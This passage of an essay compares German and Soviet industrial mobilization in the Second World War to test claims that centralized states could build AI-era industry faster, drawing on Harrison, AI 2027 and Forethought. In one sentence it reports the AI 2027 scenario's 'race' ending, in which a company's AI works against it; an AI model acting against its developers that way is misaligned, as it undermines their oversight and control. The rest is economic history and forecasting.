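# Do Authoritarian States Mobilize Industry Faster? Nazi Germany's War Economy and the Soviet Evacuation of 1941

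## What it means to mobilize industry, and the German and Soviet cases in outline

Industrial mobilization means moving labor, materials, plant and money out of civilian production and into military production or another use chosen by the state. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both mobilized for the Second World War, and from 22 June 1941 they fought each other. German leaders had planned that war, but the invasion took Soviet leaders by surprise, and the Soviet Union soon lost much of its industrial west. Yet according to Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000), Soviet arms output came within 5 percent of its wartime peak in the last quarter of 1942, 18 months before German output began to peak.

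That order looks unlikely given the two countries' resources. On the eve of war they had similar numbers of people working outside agriculture (29 million in Germany, 32.5 million in the Soviet Union), but the average German industrial worker produced more. Soviet output per worker was about 80 percent of the German level by one older estimate and at most 40 percent by a newer one. The invasion then widened the gap. In 1942 the whole Soviet economy was two thirds the size of Germany's (Barber and Harrison 2006, *Patriotic War, 1941 to 1945*).

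Some forecasters of advanced AI expect centralized states, especially China, to turn their industry to a new purpose much faster than democracies can. The German and Soviet cases help test that expectation. Both states were centralized in the relevant sense, because their leaders could reassign resources without the consent of a legislature, courts or owners, but their arms output peaked far apart.

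### Three meanings of "faster"

Saying that one country mobilizes faster than another can mean any of three things. It can mean that its government takes less time to order the change once a threat or an opportunity exists. It can mean a shorter lag between that order and the finished tank, a period that includes retooling, hiring, finding steel and settling the design. Or it can mean that the country shifts a larger share of its economy in a given time, regardless of how many weapons result.

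A state that decides to mobilize early does not always produce weapons quickly. A dictator may order rearmament years before any rival and still wait a long time for the tanks, while a government that delays until war arrives may then fill its arsenals in two years.

To measure how much of an economy has shifted to war, economists use the military burden, the share of national income spent on war in a given year. Suppose a country earns 100 billion crowns a year and spends 10 billion on war, then two years later spends 40 billion out of the same income. Its burden has risen from 10 to 40 percent, a shift of 30 percentage points. But the burden can also rise because income falls. If an invasion cuts the country's income to 80 billion while war spending stays at 40 billion, the burden rises to 50 percent even though the country is producing no more weapons than before.

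Share of peak output is a better guide to the lag. It is a year's or quarter's arms output as a percentage of the highest level the country reached in that war. A country that builds 2,000 tanks in its first year of war, 9,000 in its second and a peak of 10,000 in its third is at 20 percent of peak in the first year and 90 percent in the second. A late peak is not obviously a failure, since it may only mean that the country kept increasing its output. The percentages are also worth little without the quantities, because a country that built 90 tanks in its second year and a peak of 100 in its third would also be at 90 percent in the second.

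### Private firms under state direction, and an economy the state owned

In the Soviet command economy, the state owned the factories, set their output and allocated their inputs by order. This system dated from 1929. Harrison (2009), in *Industry and the Economy*, traces it largely to the memory of the First World War, when Russian industry switched to making weapons and had little left to sell to the peasants, who then stopped sending food to the towns. From 1930 Stalin imposed collective farming, which gave the state first claim on the harvest and led to millions of deaths.

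In practice, Soviet planning was rougher than the name suggests. In 1934, planners drew up material balances (tables matching the supply of a good to its planned uses) for only 105 commodities, according to Temin's *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s* (1991). Factories bartered for much of what the plan failed to deliver, and according to one contemporary report, there were 2,500 provincial barter agents in Moscow in 1930.

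German firms stayed in private hands, but the regime steered them with contracts, rationing and threats. It signed long-term contracts with industry groups to buy their output at fixed prices. It also rationed steel. When a mine in the Ruhr wanted to expand in 1937, officials issued a standard form stating how much steel of which type it could have, with a priority number for the steel company to follow. When the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers refused to do the government's bidding in 1934, the state took over the plant and paid compensation.

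Temin thinks private ownership meant fairly little under such conditions, and argues that managers in the two countries faced similar rewards and punishments. Buchheim and Scherner (2006) disagree in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*. They argue that firms still had ample scope to make their own production and investment plans, and that even for war-related projects the state generally offered a choice of contracts instead of using force. The Junkers case shows what could happen to an owner who refused, but it may have been unusual. Temin also grants that ownership mattered for decisions whose benefits take years to appear. A Soviet manager typically spent about three years in a post and could own no part of the plant, while a German manager could acquire shares in the firm.

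### Germany, 1933 to 1944

Hitler came to power in January 1933 and began to rearm that year, at first in secret because the Treaty of Versailles forbade it. In 1936 he told party leaders that rearmament had to take priority in economic policy, and put Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, in charge of a Four-Year Plan. Its main aim was to make Germany less dependent on imports by mining domestic iron ore, making oil from coal and producing synthetic rubber. These programs took 60 percent of German industrial investment in 1937–39, according to figures Harrison cites. The existing ministries stayed in place beneath Göring's new office, which competed with them for resources.

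Plans to convert ordinary industry were less advanced. In August 1939, days before the war, the high command complained that mobilization plans were complete only for steel, chemicals and synthetic oil. Plans for coal mining and machine tools were still being prepared, and the rest of manufacturing had none.

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939. In March 1940 Hitler created a ministry for armaments and ammunition under Fritz Todt, the engineer who had built the autobahns. Money and workers moved into arms production quickly, but weapons output did not rise in proportion. Output per worker in munitions in 1941 was about three quarters of its 1939 level. Historians have long disagreed about why German arms production peaked late.

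Todt died in a plane crash in February 1942, and Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, took over the ministry. Arms output then rose for more than two years, an increase that became known as the "armaments miracle". It peaked in July 1944, after the Allies had landed in France. By that summer German industry was producing three times as many arms as in the summer of 1941.

### The Soviet Union, 1928 to 1942

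*Barbarossa* (Harrison 1992) describes two waves of Soviet rearmament, one that accompanied the First Five-Year Plan of 1928–32 and another that began in 1937. By 1940 Soviet industry was producing 230 tanks and 700 military aircraft a month. But Soviet leaders were arming for the general possibility of war at some later date, so the army was always halfway through re-equipping. They also expected to stop any invader at the border and counterattack at once. Suggesting that an enemy might get further had become treasonous, so nobody drew up plans to evacuate the factories in the enemy's path. The delay before the decision is therefore hard to score, because the leadership decided to arm very early but refused to prepare for the deep invasion that came.

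Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Two days later Stalin set up the Evacuation Council to direct the removal of factories and people from the war zone. On 30 June, with Stalin demoralized and withdrawn to a country house, his senior colleagues proposed a war cabinet with him at its head, the State Defense Committee (GKO). It had five members at first, met at short notice, and kept no written agendas or minutes. Its orders bound every organization and citizen in the country.

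Formal planning mattered little for the next year and a half. Economic planners went on issuing quotas to factories that the Germans had captured, while individual leaders with sweeping personal authority did the work that counted:

- Lazar Kaganovich, the railways commissar, Nikolai Shvernik, the head of the trade unions, and Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy premier, ran the evacuation.
- Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, Georgy Malenkov, a party secretary, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, took on large parts of arms production and the conversion of civilian industry.
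- So did Anastas Mikoyan, the foreign trade commissar, Nikolai Voznesensky, an economist from the state planning agency, and Vyacheslav Malyshev, who ran the tank industry.

Arms output rose in the summer of 1941 and then fell, as factories were loaded onto railway wagons and supplies of coal, power and steel collapsed. Soviet plants made more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter and barely 1,000 a month in the fourth. Monthly deliveries of the two main tank models, the T-34 and the KV, fell from 540 to 400. Output reached its low point during the battle for Moscow, when shell production in the first ten days of January 1942 was 20 to 30 percent of plan.

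Soviet arms output began rising again early in 1942 and was close to its wartime peak by the last quarter of the year, but by then the civilian economy was near collapse. The system of personal chiefs gave way to a cabinet subcommittee and a gradual return to planning only around the end of 1942, as the battle of Stalingrad turned.

### The two climbs side by side

The table sets the military burden, from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, beside Harrison's later count of weapons produced.

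| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military burden, Germany | 40% | 52% | 63% | 70% | no figure |
| Military burden, Soviet Union | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, Germany (thousands) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, Soviet Union (thousands) | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| Combat aircraft, Germany (thousands) | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
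| Combat aircraft, Soviet Union (thousands) | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Guns, Germany (thousands) | 6 | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 |
| Guns, Soviet Union (thousands) | 15 | 41 | 128 | 130 | 122 |

In 1942 Germany built 34 percent as many tanks as in its best year, while the Soviet Union built 85 percent as many as in its own best year. For guns the figures were 28 and 98 percent. The gap was narrower for aircraft, at 34 and 65 percent. The Soviet Union also built four times as many tanks and three times as many guns as Germany in 1942, so its lead is not an artifact of measuring each country against its own peak. The German counts leave out production in occupied territories, particularly Czechoslovakia, and so understate what the German forces received.

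Germany mobilized early, however, if mobilization is measured by the share of national income spent on the war. That share was already half in 1941, but Germany was slower to turn the spending into weapons, and its tank output that year was about a fifth of its eventual peak.

The Soviet burden rose by 44 percentage points in two years, compared with 29 points for Germany in 1939–41, but it needs the correction for falling income described above. Soviet national income fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942. Had it held steady, the war spending of 1942 would have been roughly 40 percent of income instead of 61, which is still more than double the burden of 1940.

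Harrison also tested the shape of the two climbs formally. War production usually follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then steep, then flat as the economy runs out of things to convert. The logistic curve describes such a path:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is output as a share of its wartime peak, t is time in years from that peak, k is the ceiling the curve approaches, b governs how steeply it rises, and a shifts it along the time axis. Fitted to Soviet data, the curve has a ceiling of 1.03 times the actual peak, about what one would expect of a country that had converted nearly all it could. Fitted to German data, it has a ceiling of 569 times the actual peak. That figure is not credible, and Harrison does not accept it. Two of the three German parameters are statistically insignificant, and the German series splices together two different indexes. The bad fit does indicate that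 German arms output approached its peak too gradually to follow the usual curve.

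## The case that centralized states redirect industry faster

Those who expect centralized states to mobilize faster think that much of the time between an order and the finished product is spent waiting for consent, and that a government that does not need consent can avoid this delay. In a democracy, a new factory usually needs the consent of many people who have no reason to hurry. A legislature has to approve the money, agencies have to issue permits, neighbors can sue, owners can hold out for a better price, and workers can refuse to move.

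Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to AI in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected industrial mobilization, especially the supply of electric power, to limit the largest AI training clusters more than chips would. In a decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American projects spent years in permitting and environmental review. He therefore thought China might outbuild the United States. But he also thought the United States could find the power if it relaxed its rules, so a democracy could remove the handicap he described.

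### How command could save time

A ruler with no legislature to persuade can start rearming before the public sees a threat. Hitler began in the year he took power, and no parliament could refuse him the money. A democratic government has to persuade its legislature to fund rearmament, which may be impossible until the danger is obvious.

Courts and local authorities matter more once building starts, because any one of them can stall a project by objecting. Suppose a plant needs the consent of ten parties, such as a county, a landowner and a power company, and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree within the year is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A government that can overrule nine of them raises the chance to 90 percent.

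The plant then needs workers and materials. A government that wants 10,000 welders in a remote town can raise the wage until enough agree to come, though other employers may raise theirs in reply. A centralized state can order them to go, as Stalin's war cabinet, the GKO, had the power to do. It can also seize materials or ration them, as German officials did with steel.

Holding down consumption frees more resources than any of this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts consumption at about four fifths of what the economy produces today, and notes that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Suppose a country produces 100 crowns' worth of goods, consumes 80 and invests 20, of which 15 replace old equipment and 5 add capacity. If the government rations food, clothing and housing until consumption falls by a quarter, to 60, investment rises to 40 and the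 part that adds capacity rises fivefold, to 25. Few elected governments could ask for that in peacetime. The new factories would also need staff, so the policy works only if the state can move workers as well.

Finally, a single list of priorities keeps the parts of a program in proportion. Three ministries that compete for steel might produce 1,000 tank hulls, 600 engines and 400 guns, which is enough for only 400 complete tanks. An official with authority over all three could have moved steel and workers from hulls to guns months earlier.

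A state can have some of these powers without the others. A dictator may be able to jail any factory owner and still have ministries that fight each other for steel. The powers also help only if the ruler gives the right orders, and a government that can overrule every objection may miss the valid ones.

### China's "only advantage" in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues narrate, month by month, how superhuman AI might arrive and how the United States and China might respond. They present the scenario as their best guess and give it two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, continues despite signs that its AI is working against it. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to build a safer system.

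China centralizes first, when its leader orders the nationalization of AI research in mid-2026. Companies immediately begin sharing their findings, and over the next year the best researchers join a group led by the firm DeepCent. A new development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives more than 80 percent of the country's new AI chips.

By August 2027 centralization is China's "only advantage" in computing power, a phrase that comes from a passage about how far behind China is. China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies. Almost all of China's share goes to a single project, while rival companies divide the American share. DeepCent still moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips.

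Even in this story, the state takes control late and only partly. China has the fewest obstacles to such a decision, but its leader delays, distrusting software companies and having tried to avoid a big AI push. In the first months, only about half of China's AI computing power joins the project. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, the rest is used for work such as running social networks or sits in small, scattered clusters. Some companies have also ordered chips for other purposes and do not want to hand them all over.

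In *AI 2027*, the United States can centralize too. The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to give OpenBrain the datacenters of its American competitors. This plan remains a contingency in the race ending, but in the slowdown ending the president carries it out in November 2027. Five companies shut down their most advanced projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. This ends China's organizational advantage and leaves OpenBrain with five times DeepCent's computing power.

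That step depends on the consent of a few company leaders, who forgo lawsuits and accept token payments in exchange for a place in the merged project. According to the notes, their resistance would result in a "political and legal nightmare". Congress and the courts are too slow, divided, deferential to the president and poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. A legislature delays a project only when the project needs its vote, so here its slowness lets the executive and the company go ahead, rather than holding them back as the usual argument assumes.

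In both of the story's endings, the two countries create special economic zones in 2028, waiving ordinary regulations so that robot factories can go up quickly. In the race ending, AI acts as central planner inside the zones on both sides, but Wall Street supplies trillions of dollars, and high salaries draw in workers who have lost their jobs. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain buys car factories with a small fraction of its stock. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. The American build-up still relies on buying factories and paying workers, without seizing plants or conscripting labor.

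Kokotajlo and colleagues base their estimate of the pace of conversion on the Second World War, when the United States "and many other countries" turned car plants over to aircraft and tanks. They guess that a million superintelligent AIs could run such a conversion about five times faster. In support, they cite but heavily discount a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest datacenters in about a tenth of the normal time. Their examples of speed are therefore a democracy at war and a private American businessman. The scenario supports the claim that a centralized state can pool scarce computing power sooner, but it does not depict China converting factories faster than the United States.

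In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes the related claim that centralized coordination reinforces China's advantage in deploying AI. But the same passage cites surveys in which Chinese citizens accept AI far more readily than Western publics do. If the surveys are right, the Chinese government has less resistance to overrule, and fast adoption is weak evidence for the value of centralized command. Stimson proposes that the West earn public trust through safety testing and worker protections.

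### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes "might have a structural advantage" in such an explosion. They also discuss whether these regimes could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, and still win the race to industrial dominance. In March 2026, in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, the economist Phil Trammell discussed whether autocracies can outgrow democracies after AGI.

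A country that loses the race in AI may still win the one in industry, even though better AI should also design better robots, partly because industry takes time to build. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical industry to take off later than software and more slowly. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies right away, while a company with a perfect robot design would need years to make millions of robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a self-replicating robot stock would take very roughly a year to double the first time. One of their estimates starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate it could reproduce its capital in two years, and they think better AI management could shorten this to a year or less. A country several months behind in AI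 could therefore catch up before the leader's robots had multiplied much.

Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure by another method. He uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that machines replace all human labor and asks how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested its output in new capacity. It would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He adds that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production". Binder does not compare regimes, but his estimate implies that if permits and lawsuits held a democracy back for two years while an authoritarian rival of equal size built freely, the rival could reach four times its output and would keep that lead if both then grew at the same rate.

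Consumption matters for the same reason. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12. Over five years it would grow 8-fold, while a rival that reinvested everything would grow 32-fold. Binder models the transition with a planner who divides output between consumption now and growth later according to how much people value each, though a dictator could ignore those preferences. In today's economy, the extra factories a dictator built would stand empty for lack of workers, but in an automated one, a government that kept living standards down would gain a little more every year.

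This is probably the best argument for a structural advantage, but Binder gives a reason to doubt that the advantage is large. He expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output anyway, to stay competitive. An automated economy would also grow so fast that a democracy could raise living standards and still put most of its output into new capacity. The gap between 8-fold and 32-fold growth appears only if one country consumes half its output and its rival consumes nothing.

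Binder also doesn't think the early build-up needs a state to direct it. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods to rise, and owners of idle factories to restart them. He worries more about a country forbidding the technology than about one building slowly. If the United States banned it and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. But a ban would be hard to maintain, because if one American state barred the robots, the build-up would move to another.

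Command over labor would matter most at the beginning. Davidson and Hadshar describe an opening stage in which AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI can correct them in real time. They estimate that output could rise about tenfold: roughly double from more productive workers, triple from better-run firms, and double again from moving office workers to manual jobs. They acknowledge that people might lose some freedom in the process, and that the pace would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. A centralized state could impose the monitoring and order office workers into factories. Once robots did the physical work, this power would be much less useful, and democracies would no longer need it either.

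Davidson has also argued that AI would remove an old advantage of democracies. He told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy to emerge because a country gained from having a well-educated, free population. With AI doing the work, a country could compete without such a population. Binder similarly argues that rulers would no longer depend on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. If free societies outproduced dictatorships because free people worked better, that record may be a poor guide to an automated economy, but this shows only that dictatorships might lose a disadvantage.

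Command economies also suffered from poor information, which left Soviet factories bartering for what the plan failed to deliver. An AI with live data from every plant could do far better. A commenter on the Forethought episode agreed that advanced AI could probably replace prices for calculation, but doubted that it could work out from the outside what people want and what they would accept in return for their work. That is a serious problem for a planner who has to supply households, but less so for a government that wants robots or missiles, because the government is itself the customer. Yet a democracy could use the same planning tools. American military planners, worried about war with the Soviet Union, took up input-output analysis to study how quickly industry could turn to arms again.

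Either an authoritarian or a democratic government might try to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay by Davidson, describes how the leader in AI might come to produce more than everyone else combined. A Forethought summary adds that this would happen "only if it was trying hard to do so". One obstacle is that technology leaks to other countries, and stopping the leaks would take a large, coordinated effort. The essay suggests that such an effort might come from a small group that had staged a coup or from an American-led bloc determined to outgrow authoritarian countries.

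### What the wartime record would have to show

Supporters of this view could cite Germany's peacetime rearmament. Hitler decided early to rearm, and the Four-Year Plan's programs soon absorbed most industrial investment, with no election or court to interrupt them. Supporters could also cite the Soviet Union, which built nearly four times as many tanks in 1942 as in 1941, despite losing much of its industrial west.

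The German example is good evidence that a dictator can decide early and shift money on a large scale, but not that industry then responds quickly, since German weapons output lagged behind spending. If historians can trace that delay to the way the dictatorship worked, the case that centralized states redirect industry faster becomes much weaker. If the cause was half-finished factories or a shortage of machine tools, we can learn little about regimes from the delay.

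The Soviet example fits the theory better, but formal planning had largely broken down by then, and a few men with broad personal authority were running the war economy. It therefore supports the claim that leaders who can overrule anyone redirect industry faster more than the claim that a single list of priorities does. Even that evidence would be weaker if most of the speed came from factories the Soviet Union had built for mass production before the war, from Allied supplies, or from a fear of conquest that would have made any government act quickly.

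Comparison with democracies is the most direct test. If democracies converted their industry just as quickly once they had decided to, then central command does little to shorten the lag between decision and conversion, and its advantage lies in deciding sooner. A fair comparison has to measure time from the decision, because a country that waits until war arrives will seem slow even if its factories convert within months. It also has to account for each country's resources, since a rich economy with idle plants can expand faster than a poor one already at full capacity.

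Germany and the Soviet Union were both dictatorships, so dictatorship alone cannot explain why output peaked so much later in one than in the other. Defenders of central command can reply that Germany was not centralized enough, since firms stayed in private hands and Göring's office competed with the ministries it was supposed to direct. If they are right, concentrating authority over arms production should have raised German output. Without a test like this, they could call every slow dictatorship insufficiently centralized, and no evidence could count against the theory.

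## The case that dictatorship slows mobilization, and the case that regime type matters little

Defenders of central command can blame Germany's late peak on divided authority, but their critics answer that dictators divide authority on purpose. A ruler who fears a coup must guard against his own people and ministers as well as the enemy, and his precautions hinder weapons production. Other scholars think both sides exaggerate the importance of regime type and emphasize instead how rich a country was before the war, how badly the enemy threatened it and what it had already built.

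### How a dictatorship can slow itself down

A ruler who never faces a real election can still lose power to strikes and mutinies. The Nazi leaders had seen this happen in November 1918, when German sailors mutinied, workers struck and the Kaiser fled after four years of war and hunger. The historian Tim Mason thought they feared a repeat. His *Social Policy in the Third Reich* (1993) argues that the regime never securely won over the working class, and so could not impose the sacrifices that rapid rearmament required. By the late 1930s labor was scarce and conflict had returned to the factories. Mason thought this slowed military preparations and may have influenced Hitler's foreign policy in 1938 and 1939.

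Mason and the historian Richard Overy debated whether a crisis at home pushed Hitler into war, in an exchange that includes Mason's *Germany, "Domestic Crisis" and War in 1939*. The claim about slow mobilization doesn't depend on who was right, because the government's fear of its workers could have slowed mobilization without causing the war.

The argument that fear of unrest slowed Nazi mobilization depends on how much the regime spared civilians. Adam Tooze, in *Solicitous dictatorship*, agrees that the Nazis understood the need for a cohesive home front better than the Kaiser's government had, and did far better at securing food rations. But he also describes their rearmament as the largest shift of resources to the military that any capitalist state had made in six years of peace, at the expense of housing and private consumption. Once the war began, occupied countries supplied roughly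 a quarter of the resources for the German war effort. Fear of unrest may therefore have affected who made the sacrifices more than how large they were.

A dictator also has reason to fear his colleagues. A minister who controlled all arms production, along with the steel and workers it needed, might become powerful enough to replace him. So a cautious ruler gives overlapping jobs to several people who distrust one another and compete for his favor. Each asks for more steel than he needs, hides his reserves and starts projects that duplicate a rival's. Ministers in democracies fight over budgets too, but a prime minister who promotes a strong colleague risks only losing office.

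Göring's Four-Year Plan office, which competed with the ministries beneath it, seems to fit this theory. Speer later blamed Germany's poor results on "overbred organisation". Harrison doubts that explanation because Soviet weapons procurement was bureaucratic too, and because Speer had reason to exaggerate the obstacles he had overcome. Stalin's behavior in 1941 also fits the theory poorly, since he gave a handful of colleagues sweeping powers over industry. A defender of the theory could argue that Stalin took this risk because the German army had become more dangerous to him than his colleagues were.

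Bad news reaches a dictator slowly. In what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma, the more people fear a ruler, the less honestly they tell him what they think, so he cannot distinguish real supporters from frightened ones. The same fear can distort production figures. Suppose a factory makes 75 engines a month and its report passes through three offices, each of which adds 10 percent to please the office above. The ruler reads that it made about 100 (75 × 1.1³) and orders aircraft for about 25 engines that don't exist.

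Yang (2024), in *China*, treats this lack of information as one of autocracy's two basic problems. A democratic government learns what is going wrong from elections, independent groups and a free press. A ruler who suppresses them has to rely on local officials, who have little incentive to be truthful. Under Mao, Chinese officials often sent inaccurate reports to their superiors and sometimes exaggerated good conditions to show their loyalty. Yang cites the famine of 1959–61, in which failures of information and misallocated food led to an estimated 30 million deaths.

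But weapons may be easier to check than harvests. An army soon notices if its tanks fail to arrive, and it has good reason to complain. Before the war, according to Harrison, Soviet procurement agencies had developed a coercive system for rejecting substandard arms. A dictator can get accurate figures about some things by having one group of officials inspect another, though the inspectors may also be afraid.

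The other basic problem Yang identifies is that an autocrat cannot make believable promises. An owner may invest less in an aircraft factory if the state could later seize it, as the Nazis seized the Junkers plant. Germany's long-term contracts could reduce this fear. The Soviet government had no private owners to reassure, but its managers still had to worry about arrest.

Even a well-informed ruler can be wrong, and someone must be able to correct him. Before the invasion, nobody could safely question the Soviet plan to hold the border, so the factories had no evacuation plan. In a democracy, an opposition party or newspaper can attack a bad policy, and colleagues can remove the leader who insists on it. In Britain, Neville Chamberlain resigned in May 1940 after a revolt in his own party over the conduct of the war.

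Fear can also push subordinates into mistakes. *Rulers and generals* presents a model in which a ruler judges a general by past results and dismisses one who refuses to attack. Under an autocrat, a general who has suffered a defeat can clear his name only with an immediate victory, so he gambles, and one defeat leads to further errors. The paper illustrates this by contrasting how Hitler and Churchill dealt with their generals. Its subject is battle, but an official who has missed a production target might gamble in the same way by promising to meet an impossible one.

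### Why elected leaders might try harder

These mechanisms explain why a dictator may get poor results from the resources he commits, and selectorate theory explains why he might also commit fewer. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues argue that democratic leaders are more inclined than autocrats to shift extra resources into a war, because they are more likely to lose office if defeated.

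The theory assumes all leaders want to stay in power. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a lecture on regime type and war, defines the selectorate (S) as everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. A British prime minister needs a little over half the votes in a little over half the constituencies, or about a quarter of voters. A dictator may need only some generals, police chiefs and party bosses.

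A leader can reward this coalition in two ways. Private goods, such as money, villas and monopolies, go only to its members. Public goods, such as national defense, benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has 100 million crowns left over and can either hand it to supporters or spend it on the war, which would improve the odds of victory by an amount worth 500 crowns to each citizen:

- With a coalition of 1,000, each member could have received 100,000 crowns. They would rather have the money, so a leader who wants to keep them happy pays it out.
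- With a coalition of 10 million, each member could have received only 10 crowns. They would rather have the better odds, so the leader spends the money on the war.

In general, spending the money on the war is better for the leader's supporters when

v > R / W

where v is what each supporter gains from the better odds, R is the sum available and W is the size of the coalition. As W grows, the right-hand side shrinks, and the leader has more reason to fight hard. The democratic leader in this story is no more public-spirited than the dictator, and simply has too many supporters to bribe.

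The same logic explains why defeat is politically more dangerous for a democratic leader. A dictator who loses a war can keep paying his generals, who have gained little from public policy anyway and know that a rival might leave them out of the next coalition. If a leader needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from a selectorate of a million, a randomly chosen member would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a place under a successor. The theory calls this fraction, W/S, the loyalty norm, and when it is small, supporters have good reason to tolerate failure. Voters in a democracy risk much less by changing sides, and a defeated government has few private rewards to keep them loyal.

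How well this applies to the Second World War depends on what defeat would have meant. If a dictator can lose a province and stay in power, v is small for his supporters. If the enemy intends to conquer the country and kill its rulers, v may exceed a very large bribe, and the dictator should fight as hard as any democratic leader. Stalin was in that position from June 1941, and Hitler was in it at least once the war turned against Germany. So the theory implies that regimes differ most before survival is at stake.

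The theory also concerns how much a government spends, not how quickly a factory can turn the money into tanks. Goldsmith (2007), in *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory*, found that democracies bore lower defense burdens than other states in peacetime but made greater efforts in war. A democracy could thus start a war badly armed and still fit the theory, if it then raised its military burden more than a comparable dictatorship did.

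The political scientist Michael Desch set out his doubts in a 2002 article subtitled "Why Regime Type Hardly Matters". According to the summary in Biles (2013), *Butter Versus Guns*, Desch argues that democracies have often won wars alongside dictatorships that supplied most of the troops, and that some of the winning coalitions were more than twice as strong as their opponents on certain measures. Desch also cites research suggesting that a government's ability to extract wealth depends on how long the regime has been established. If democracies tend to be rich, their wealth could explain a strong war effort that others attribute to their elections.

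### The argument from wealth

Economic historians have developed that last point furthest. In *Economics of the World Wars*, Broadberry and Harrison (2008) hold that a country's level of development acted as a "multiplier of size" in both world wars. Before the First World War, Britain had 46 million people and its colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had 380 million. The colonies' total output was about the same as Britain's, but their average income was below $700 a year, against nearly $5,000 in Britain (in 1990 prices). Most of the colonies' output went to keeping people alive, so the British government could mobilize far more from its own population than from its colonial subjects.

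A poor country has trouble mobilizing because so many of its people work in farming and produce little surplus food. The harvest suffers when the army takes young men and horses, and farmers stop selling food when there is nothing to buy with the money, as Russian peasants did in the First World War. British and American farmers, by contrast, grew more in response to higher wartime prices. Richer countries also had the officials, roads and banks that a government needs to tax people and move supplies.

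Wealth can also make mistakes less damaging. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, quotes a German minister complaining in 1917 of new factories that stood idle for lack of coal and workers, and American army officers warning in March 1942 of "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns". The United States could absorb such waste, but Germany in 1917 could not. Bad planning is therefore not unique to dictatorships, although it may matter that the American officers could put their complaint in writing.

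Harrison tested the argument statistically. Across 20 national cases from the two wars, prewar income per head and which war it was together account for about three fifths of the variation in how total output changed. But richer countries also tended to be farther from the fighting. When Harrison adds distance, income is no longer statistically significant, so part of the apparent effect of wealth may be due to distance from the fighting.

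A second test comes closer to mobilization as such. It uses 14 cases and measures how many percentage points of national income a country shifted to the war in its first full year of fighting. For the Second World War, Harrison's estimates amount to

shift = −2.129 + 0.279 ln(Y) − 0.177 D + 0.316 C

Here Y is prewar income per head in 1990 dollars. D is 1 for countries an ocean away from the war and 0 for others, and C is 1 for the Soviet command economy and 0 for all others. A nearby market economy with an income of $3,000 per head would shift about 10 percent of national income in a year, and one with $6,000 would shift about 30 percent. A command economy with $3,000 would shift about 42 percent. By this estimate, the Soviet system raised mobilization as much as tripling income per head would have.

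That is a very large effect for a variable that at first seems to belong to the opposing argument. Harrison accepts it and writes that Stalin broke the rules that governed market economies. Judged by size and development alone, the Soviet Union should have lost the war in 1942. Broadberry and Harrison explain its survival mainly by the collective farms, which kept supplying food to soldiers and war workers. An elected government could hardly have imposed collective farming.

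The estimate deserves some suspicion, however, because only one country had a command economy. C therefore measures everything unusual about the Soviet Union in 1942, including a devastating invasion and a collapse in national income that raised the share spent on the war. The test cannot separate the effects of Soviet institutions from those of the German attack. Command also did not help the Soviet Union put a larger share of its people into uniform than its income would suggest, because it needed so many workers to feed and supply them.

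Harrison also concludes that the difference between what the German and Soviet armies ordered "lay in policy, not system". Military chiefs in both countries could get the weapons they asked for, but the Germans asked for variety and frequent improvements, while the Soviets accepted simpler weapons in larger numbers. The remark covers only this demand for weapons, so it does not contradict his view that the command economy helped the Soviet Union shift its resources.

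### Threat and preparation

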